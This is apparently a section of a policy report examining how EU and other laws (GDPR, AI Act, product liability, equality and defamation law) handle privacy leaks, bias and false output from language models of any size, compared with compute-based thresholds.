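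Repetition mattered even more than model size. Across all their tests, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in the training data, and 1,191 (27%) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. An address can be repeated because, for example, it is in an email signature that every reply copies. People whose details appear in many places are therefore the most exposed, whether or not they put the details there themselves.

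Memorization is the strongest counterexample to the claim that these harms do not grow with size. It increased with model size in every family that Carlini and colleagues tested and in Pythia, and Hooker concedes the point. But the increase starts far below any legal threshold. Training the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on one pass through the Pile takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip running at full speed can perform in two weeks. That model reproduced 2.7 percent of the personal details. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6 percent, and 10^25 FLOP is about 600 times the compute needed to train it.

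The trend is also much less reliable across models from different developers, and a threshold has to apply to all of them. Carlini and colleagues found that Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is more than 500 times smaller. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data but had also changed the mix of sources, so the researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

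A cleaner comparison suggests that models reproduce less of their training data when duplicates are removed from it. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, a model trained on deduplicated text reproduced 1.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a model trained on the original. Deduplication did not help with passages that occurred hundreds of times, perhaps because the software missed copies with small differences.

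Companies can add personal data to a trained model by fine-tuning it on their own documents. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested this with synthetic data and found that larger models reproduced more personal information, though the amount also depended on their architecture. Fine-tuning usually takes very little compute, so a company can train a model on a customer database without bringing it noticeably closer to a threshold.

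### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the total amount of information that a model can memorize. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and kept adding strings until the amount the model stored stopped rising. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that gives:

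3.6 × 8 billion = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

Llama 3 8B has room in principle for about 870 million ten-digit phone numbers, without names, at about 33 bits each. But it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 520 for every bit of storage, so it can have memorized only a tiny part of its training text.

The estimate is an upper limit, so it does not show what a particular model has stored. Most of the capacity may go to grammar and general knowledge, and some of the rest may be impossible to extract. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity test had 20 million parameters, 1/400 as many as Llama 3 8B. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a similar experiment with different models. For a model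 with 8 billion parameters, those rates give 2 gigabytes and about 0.8 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues also found that memorization of individual texts increases with the number of parameters but decreases with the amount of training text. Compute increases with both, so a developer who doubles the parameters and halves the text uses the same compute and falls under the same compute thresholds, but probably gets a model that memorizes more of each text.

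GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B, compared at the start of this report, are an extreme case. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 had about 2.1 bits of capacity for each training token, and Llama 3 8B has about 0.002. GPT-3 had roughly a thousand times as much capacity per token, although Llama 3 8B took more than twice the compute to train. The ratio of parameters to training text would probably give regulators a better simple proxy for memorization than compute, though it would not capture the effect of repetition.

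Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on large amounts of text without duplicates reproduced passages from the training data no more often than passages that weren't in it. A model trained on trillions of tokens is therefore fairly unlikely to reproduce an address that appears once, on an obscure page. But developers can't promise everyone this protection, because they rarely know how often each person's details occur in their data.

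### Extraction from newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small, because researchers need the training data to check what a model has memorized and few companies publish it. The evidence from commercial models concerns books rather than personal data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered long passages of published books from all four commercial models it tested in 2025, despite the companies' safeguards.

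Training data probably contains far more copies and quotations of a famous novel than of a private person's address, so that result cannot be used to estimate how often models reproduce personal data. It does show that large, post-trained models still contain long passages of memorized text. There seems to be no public count of real email addresses or phone numbers from the flagship models of late 2026 that is comparable with Pythia's.

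Some text reported as extracted from a model's training data is predictable rather than memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia passages to test OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data. The model correctly produced 7.5 percent of ten-token passages from its training data, but also 1.8 percent of similar passages written after its training. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore predictable text.

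Email addresses and phone numbers are short, so they raise the same doubt. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have built some addresses from a common pattern, such as a first name, a surname and the company's domain. Counting these addresses as memorized is an error in a study of memorization, but the distinction makes no difference to a person whose real address a stranger receives.

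### Inferring private attributes

A model can also infer personal facts that a writer never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Removing duplicates from the training data does not prevent this, because the clue is in the user's own text.

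The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, income and place of birth. Llama 2 was right 51 percent of the time with 7 billion parameters and 66 percent with 70 billion. GPT-4 reached about 85 percent. The researchers scored the answers against their own careful readings of the profiles, which the users had not confirmed, so the true accuracy could be somewhat different.

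Larger models therefore seem better at inferring personal data, at least within a family. But the smaller Llama 2 model took only about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, below even the lower European threshold of 10^23. It still got half the answers right, which may be enough for someone who wants to send targeted advertising or scam messages to a million people.

Existing protections did not help much. After a commercial tool removed places, ages, names and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still inferred location with 55 percent accuracy, down from 86 percent. The tool missed regional slang and other indirect clues. Few of the models refused the requests, and Staab and colleagues suggest that developers had concentrated on preventing more obviously harmful content.

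In 2026, Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the test on ten smaller models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using invented conversations. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but this pattern did not hold across families. Gemma-4-12B outperformed the larger Qwen3-14B, and Llama-2-13B did worse than several smaller models. Because the largest model had only twice as many parameters as the smallest, differences in training could easily hide an effect of size.

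### False statements about people

Models invent facts about people for the same reasons they invent other facts, which an earlier section covered. But data protection law also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. This right is hard to put into practice because a language model has no entry that an engineer can simply edit.

Noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI about inaccurate personal data. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

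The second and more serious complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man with no criminal record who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which would make the story more believable to a neighbour. Noyb argued that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

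A larger model would probably make fewer such errors, but it may also reveal more correct details. In tests by Makhlouf and colleagues, 0.3 percent of the email addresses that the smallest Pythia model produced were real. The share was 4.1 percent for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and 7.5 percent for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from another family.

### What triggers duties under the GDPR

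The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data, which includes collecting, storing, using and publishing it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, must have a legal basis, tell people what it is doing and respond when they ask to see, correct or delete their data. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it offers a service to people in the EU, and none of these rules depend on how much compute is used.

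Article 35 also requires controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment is a written analysis of the risks and the measures to reduce them. Examples of such processing include automated profiling that leads to important decisions about people, and large-scale use of sensitive data. "Large-scale" refers to the people and data involved, not to the size of a model.

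A hospital that fine-tunes a 1-billion-parameter model on the records of 200,000 patients would almost certainly need an assessment. A weather service could train a model with 10^26 FLOP on satellite measurements and have no GDPR duties for the training, because temperatures and wind speeds are not personal data. For privacy breaches, the GDPR's trigger seems better chosen than a compute threshold. But it covers almost every language model, so it gives authorities little help in deciding which ones to examine first.

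### When a model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model counts as anonymous, a company can store and share it without a legal basis, although the company still needs one for any personal data it puts into the model or gets out of it. Whether models count as anonymous therefore matters to the thousands of businesses that run copies of downloadable models.

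The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary queries, must be insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Developers need documents and test results to support a claim that their model is anonymous.

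Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite position in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model contains no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships that no longer refer to an identifiable person. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data. People could still assert their rights over what users type in and what the system produces, but not over the parameters.

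The capacity estimates partly support Hamburg's argument, since most training text leaves no recoverable trace. But a set of numbers can still hold personal information, as a compressed photograph of someone's face does, and the argument is hard to reconcile with a model that produces hundreds of real people's email addresses.

The Board's test fits the evidence better, though it will be difficult to apply. Cooper and colleagues found signs that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized passages that it would produce with a probability as low as 10^-27. No realistic number of attempts would recover such a passage, so memorization of this kind might still count as insignificant. The result of the test depends on what people can extract from a model rather than on the compute used to train it, although within a family trained on the same data, a larger model is more likely to fail.

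The Board added that unlawful training can affect whether a company may lawfully use the model, unless the model is anonymous. A business that downloads a small model therefore has a reason to ask how the developer obtained the training data, though few businesses can check the answer.

### The cases against OpenAI and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone furthest in enforcing these rules. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT, ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. That leak did not involve memorization and could have happened with a model of any size. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

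In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had not identified a legal basis for training its models before it began to process personal data. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, basing its judgment on which country's authority had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main European office in one member state deals mainly with that state's authority. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened its formal proceedings.

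The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date. The court disagreed and held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. The court annulled the fine on this ground without examining whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Christakis and Monga point out in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The ruling therefore sets no precedent that training on scraped personal data is lawful, but it means that a company can take a pending case away from one authority by setting up an office in another country.

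The Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. According to the EDPB's case summary, *AI*, the breaches concerned the legal basis, the information given to users and the duty to build data protection into a service. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model. Its statement on the decision, *AI* (2025), notes that Luka has appealed against the fine.

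Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek shows most clearly that the GDPR applies to models below the compute threshold. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed the ban in January 2025, when the service ran on DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning model built on it. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk.

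Elsewhere, authorities have achieved more through negotiation than fines. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on European users' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. The authority also went to court over X's use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

But according to a Cross-Border Data Forum article, Europe has produced only one final decision about the period when ChatGPT was launched, and the Rome court annulled it. Complaints in Poland, France and Austria had not led to a final decision by March 2026. The GDPR's rules cover models of every size, which answers part of the critics' complaint about thresholds, but they have so far done little for people whose data a model reveals or gets wrong.

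### Proposed changes to the GDPR

EU lawmakers are considering whether to make it easier to train AI models on personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI is already in force, while the part on data is still being negotiated. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the data part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

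Their text would state explicitly that a company may process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest" (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). A company relying on this basis does not need people's consent, but under the existing rules it must show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data and that people's interests do not outweigh its own. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, and the Board accepts in its Opinion that they can in some cases, but its use for training is legally disputed. The change would settle much of that dispute in the developers' favour.

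The headline of noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the plan "digital expropriation", and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) says it weakens data protection. But the member states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition, which might have made it easier to argue that a model's parameters are anonymous.

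None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is not expected to adopt a position before February 2027, and Parliament and the member states must then negotiate with the Commission's help. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. If the member states' version survives, it will make unlawful collection, the first of the four breaches, harder to prove against developers of models of any size, but it would not affect how easily someone can extract a memorized phone number from a model.

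## Rules that apply whatever the model's size

The GDPR applies to what an organisation does with personal data. Many other laws apply to a use of AI, such as ranking job applicants, or to a kind of output, such as fake nude pictures, and some apply only once somebody has suffered damage. None of these laws depends on training compute, so they can cover an 8-billion-parameter model as easily as a frontier model. But they deal with some of the four harms much better than others, and the EU has just postponed the most important of its own such laws.

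### High-risk uses

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, and may be built on someone else's model. The compute thresholds apply only to models. For systems, the Act defines four levels of risk based on their purpose, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, and most of the duties apply to high-risk systems.

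Some high-risk systems are safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The rest appear in a list of uses, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page reproduces. The list covers only specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services, and does not include general chatbots. It includes pricing life or health insurance but not car insurance. It also includes tools that help judges research the law but not the same tools in law firms, although lawyers filed the invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

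Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples. Software that scores CVs and proposes a top five is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a main input to their decision. Software that only checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. A tool that looks for non-inclusive wording in job advertisements is outside the category altogether. Angene (2026) also stresses, in a summary for employers titled *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, that a tool stays in the category even if a human makes the final decision.

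The provider of a high-risk system must use training and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative", according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. It must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Article 15 of the Act requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state. These duties address bias and, for the listed uses, false output.

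These rules are harder to apply to a system built on a foundation model. A recruitment company that downloads Llama 3 8B cannot inspect the text that Meta trained it on. It can examine the data it used for fine-tuning and test the finished tool by swapping the names on CVs. The test is probably more informative than inspecting Meta's training text would be.

The Act also doesn't set a limit on bias. Wachter expected that the technical standards meant to fill in the details would leave open how much disparity between groups is acceptable. A provider could find that its recruitment tool shortlists one group 10 percent less often than another and still not know whether that is too much. Providers of recruitment tools also assess their own compliance and need not publish the result.

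Another obstacle is that the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which a provider may need to find out whether its tool disadvantages some applicants. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed providers and users of any AI system or model to process sensitive data to detect and correct serious biases, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It does not require anyone to check for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

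### Labels and banned output

Article 50 of the Act covers AI systems at every level of risk. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must label them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that these duties began on 2 August, though providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the marks.

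The European Commission presents Article 50 partly as a response to misinformation and impersonation. Its labels should help most with deepfakes, which usually deceive people by passing for real pictures or recordings. Labels are less useful on text, because they show who or what wrote a claim but not whether it is true.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, anyone who publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is sensible for newspapers, but a propaganda site with a nominal editor could also claim it. The Act also exempts personal use, so people who post AI text privately don't have to disclose it. A propagandist who runs a downloaded model can ignore the rule, at little risk if he lives outside the EU.

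The ban on "nudification" systems, which applies from 2 December 2026, is stricter. It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law by selling a system made to generate such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Users break it only if they generate such material on purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on systemic-risk models.

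This is probably the clearest example in the Act of a rule based on a harm rather than a model's size. Image models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP can do this damage, and the law considers what the provider did to prevent it. The explanatory part of the amendment mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A similar test might work for memorized phone numbers, since a filter can search for them. It would be harder to apply to bias, because a single biased ranking can't be distinguished from a fair one, or to hallucination, because a filter would need a way to check whether the output is true.

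### The Digital Omnibus and the order of enforcement

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus introduced the nudification ban and postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Rules in the AI Act | Trigger | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Eight older bans, such as social scoring | Use | February 2025 |
| Duties for systemic-risk models | Mostly compute above 10^25 FLOP | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
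| Transparency duties | Interaction or output | August 2026, or December 2026 for marks in older systems |
| Nudification ban | Output | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list | Use | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Use | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

For 16 months, therefore, the Commission can fine the developer of a very large model for failing to assess systemic risks, but no authority can use the Act's high-risk rules against the seller of a biased recruitment tool. This makes the critics' complaint stronger in practice than on paper, because the other parts of the Act that defenders of thresholds might cite as dealing with everyday harms will not fully apply until the end of 2027.

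Some tools will escape even then. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that selling one unit in time is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could in principle go on selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. Software changes often, so many tools will probably lose this protection before long, but it gives companies a reason to put off improvements. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

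According to the regulation, the EU delayed the rules because missing technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It had not come to prefer compute as a trigger. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through the European Parliament, said in its *AI Act* press release that they extended certain timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". Still, the delay supports the defenders' point that counting operations is easier than judging risk, since nobody has yet settled what "sufficiently representative" data means for a hospital, a bank or a recruitment agency.

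In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. For example, a company that builds a medical device on its own language model may have to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, those for high-risk systems, medical device law and the GDPR, each with its own paperwork.

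The Omnibus partly reflects this view. The Commission may now waive individual high-risk requirements where product law gives equal protection, and machinery now falls almost entirely under its own sector's rules. Organisations that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights can reuse parts of their data protection assessment. These changes seem reasonable where two laws require the same analysis. But a data protection assessment will not normally show whether a tool ranks women lower, so much of what looks like duplication is a check for a different harm.

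### Product liability

Liability law applies after something has gone wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Whatever the model's size, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Companies that adapt a model can be liable too. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a business that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the directive. One of their examples is an AI assistant in a factory that retrieves an outdated maintenance manual and puts workers in danger. The fault is in the documents, so testing the original model would not have revealed it.

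The main limit is the directive's definition of damage:

| What goes wrong | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| AI software injures someone or causes a recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| It destroys private property or personal files | Yes |
| A false answer leads only to a financial loss | No |
| A biased ranking costs someone a job interview | No |
| A model reveals a private phone number | No |
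| A campaign spreads AI-written falsehoods | No, unless they cause damage of the kinds above |

Even the first row is uncertain when the cause is a hallucination. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The new directive likewise says that information is not a product. Someone hurt by a chatbot's false answer would have to argue that the software malfunctioned, and the courts have yet to decide whether a false answer counts as a malfunction.

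Wachter objects that the directive leaves most of the harm from AI uncompensated, because it is immaterial or falls on society as a whole. She asks how a court would put a price on the humiliation of a Black traveller whose face an airport scanner fails to recognise, or on language models slowly eroding common knowledge. Defects are also difficult to prove, since the documents a company must disclose may make sense only to an expert. Few people sue anyway, and Wachter cites Commission figures of 209 to 452 product liability cases a year in the whole EU, at most about one per million inhabitants.

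Wachter is right about the directive, but other European laws fill some of the gap. For example, the GDPR allows compensation for distress, and equality law allows it for discrimination. The remaining gap is mostly harm to society, for which no individual can claim. Wachter would rather have regulators order recalls, redesigns and outside audits, because a company can treat damages as a cost of doing business. Such orders seem the better remedy for bias in particular, since paying one applicant does not change how the tool ranks the next.

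A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal mattered less than it may seem because, by Wachter's reading, the draft did not cover decisions in which a human played a part, so an employer could have avoided it by having someone approve each rejection. Claimants now depend on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

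### Discrimination claims

Equality law predates language models and applies regardless of the technology used. In the United States, the leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

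Workday replied that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates. The rulings matter because an applicant may be able to sue the company that built a tool, and that company can fix it for every employer at once.

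Mobley does not have to show that anyone intended to discriminate. A practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good business reason. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb for this, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most successful group's. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 400 white applicants and 27 of 300 Black applicants:

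White applicants: 60 / 400 = 15%

Black applicants: 27 / 300 = 9%

9 / 15 = 0.6, which is below 0.8

This rule is also a threshold, but it measures the harm itself. It can miss small effects. GPT-3.5's gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men, described in the section on bias, would fail the rule only if fewer than about 8 percent of women got a yes. Applying the rule also requires the figures for all applicants. A court can order a company to hand them over, but a rejected applicant does not have them when deciding whether to sue.

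European applicants face the same difficulty. Employers in the EU may not discriminate indirectly either, and once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it. But in 2012, in a case brought by a Russian-born engineer in Germany, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else. An employer's refusal to give any information can count against it, but an applicant whom a model ranked 41st out of 80 will usually have no reason to suspect discrimination.

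### False statements in court

Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, so it applies to some hallucinations, though the results so far are mixed. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia dismissed the case in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim and had seen a warning that ChatGPT could be wrong, and because Walters had suffered no loss.

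A German court was stricter in September 2025, when the Hamburg regional court provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact was financed with tax money. The outcomes may differ partly because Walters sought damages, whereas Campact wanted the statement to stop. Grok had also posted its claim publicly on X.

A business can be held liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2022, Air Canada's website assistant wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal did not need to know which model the assistant used, or whether it used a language model at all.

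These cases show that courts can deal with false statements when there is an identifiable victim and a measurable loss. Courts can do little against a false claim about vaccines or an election, because it defames no one in particular.

### Colorado and China

Whether Colorado's law covers a system depends on the decision the system influences. In 2024 the state passed an act requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when automated technology plays a material part in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing or loans. If the decision is unfavourable, they will have to explain it and let the person correct wrong data and ask for a human review. These requirements directly address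 applicants' lack of information, but the new law drops the general duty to take care to prevent discrimination.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that are open to the public. They require providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and reputation, and make their output more accurate. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The technical standard for that assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must pass.

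As written, the Chinese rules cover all four harms in models of any size. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Because the authorities can treat a true but unwelcome statement as a failure, a high pass rate is poor evidence that a model is truthful.

Colorado's law covers a tool that ranks job applicants but not a chatbot that invents a court decision. China's measures apply to that chatbot if it is offered to the public. They don't cover a ranking tool that a company uses internally, though Chinese privacy law has a separate rule on automated decisions.

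### A ranking tool and a chatbot under EU law

Suppose a small software company downloads Llama 3 8B, fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of old job applications, and sells it to employers to rank candidates. A much larger company offers a general chatbot whose model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Both operate in the EU.

The fine-tuning takes 6 × 8 billion × 50 million, or 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is one hundred-thousandth of the compute at which the software company would normally count as the provider of a new model. Meta therefore keeps the duties for the model, while the software company is the provider of the ranking system.

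| Rules | Ranking tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties for the model's developer | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties | No | Yes, enforceable now |
| High-risk duties | From December 2027, unless it was on sale earlier and has not changed significantly | Only if someone puts it to a listed use |
| Article 50 | Marking, if it writes text such as summaries | Yes |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes |
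| Equality law | Yes, mainly against the employer | Only when an answer affects a decision such as hiring |
| Product liability | Hardly ever, since a lost job is not covered damage | For injury, damaged property or lost files |

A rejected applicant can already sue the employer if she finds out that the tool ranks applicants with Turkish names lower. Once the postponed rules apply, the software company will have to check for such bias before selling the tool, and employers will have to tell applicants that they use it. Applicants will also be able to ask for an explanation of the decision, a right that Wachter counts among the Act's real improvements.

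The chatbot's developer has more duties today, but few of them concern this kind of bias. A personnel manager might paste 80 CVs into the chatbot and ask for the best five. Under Article 25, anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, her employer could therefore have to meet the same requirements as the software company, probably without knowing it. The chatbot's developer does not have to help if it has clearly ruled out such uses. An inspector would also have trouble discovering the use, because it took place only in a browser conversation.

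Some harms fall outside both routes. The ranking tool may mark down everyone who used an unusual CV template, which is unfair but affects no group that equality law protects. The chatbot may suggest slightly less ambitious careers to girls than to boys, but no employer has made a decision and no particular girl could show that she lost anything.

False advice can also fall outside the rules. If the chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting a rent increase, his loss is purely financial, so the Product Liability Directive does not cover it. The use is not on the high-risk list, and one tenant's loss is not a systemic risk. A paying subscriber might have a claim under his contract, though the terms of service probably include a warning to check the answers. If the same mistake costs 200,000 tenants €30 each, the total is €6 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over €30.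 A consumer association could sue for all of them, but only if it can show that the company broke a consumer protection law, and giving a wrong answer does not necessarily break one.

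## Other ways to decide which models are regulated

The combined loss of the 200,000 tenants who lost €30 each was large only because so many people used the same chatbot. A legislator who wanted to impose extra duties on such a model could use its number of users as the trigger, the condition that brings a model or company under those duties. Other possible triggers are the number of products that depend on the model, its test results and its developer's spending.

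In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert group that advised Governor Newsom explains how to choose what triggers regulation. The group recommends starting with a trigger that fits the law's purpose, then asking when the quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does fairly well on these practical questions, but it is a poor match for a law meant to reduce bias or false answers.

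### Counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) works out how the EU could count a model's users. The researchers wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They are concerned that a chat assistant influences what its users read and how they see a subject. A slight slant hardly matters in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people have similar conversations. For example, a popular model might tend to argue against AI regulation or put gender stereotypes into the stories it writes.

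A model doesn't have to be at the frontier to do this. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think it is almost certainly causing harm already. They do not measure that harm. The persuasion experiments described earlier make it plausible, but researchers told those models to persuade people, and an unintended slant may well have a smaller effect.

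They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, such as by typing a question into a chatbot or uploading a document for analysis. They exclude people who only read an AI-written article or receive an automated decision, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count toward every major model's reach.

That exclusion makes reach possible to count, but it leaves out many of the people bias harms most. If 500 recruiters use a model to rank 2 million job applicants, the model's reach is 500, because only the recruiters are counted.

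The count depends on how people access the model. Many companies use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model.

| Access | What the host counts each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app with an account | Accounts that send more than N requests | Small, since one account is usually one person |
| Website or app without an account | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
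| API | Accounts that send more than N requests | One account may belong to an app with many users |

N should be higher than one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. To correct for the weakness of API counts, the company behind each app would report its own users. Suppose a developer's chatbot has 4 million users with accounts and 500,000 without, and 3,000 customers use its API. One of those customers runs a language-learning app with 6 million users:

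4,000,000 + 500,000 + 3,000 + 6,000,000 = 10,503,000

Without the app's own report, the total would have been about 4.5 million. If a million people use both the chatbot and the app, the true figure is about 9.5 million. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible overall. That may be optimistic for very popular models, but an error of 10 percent matters only for models near the threshold.

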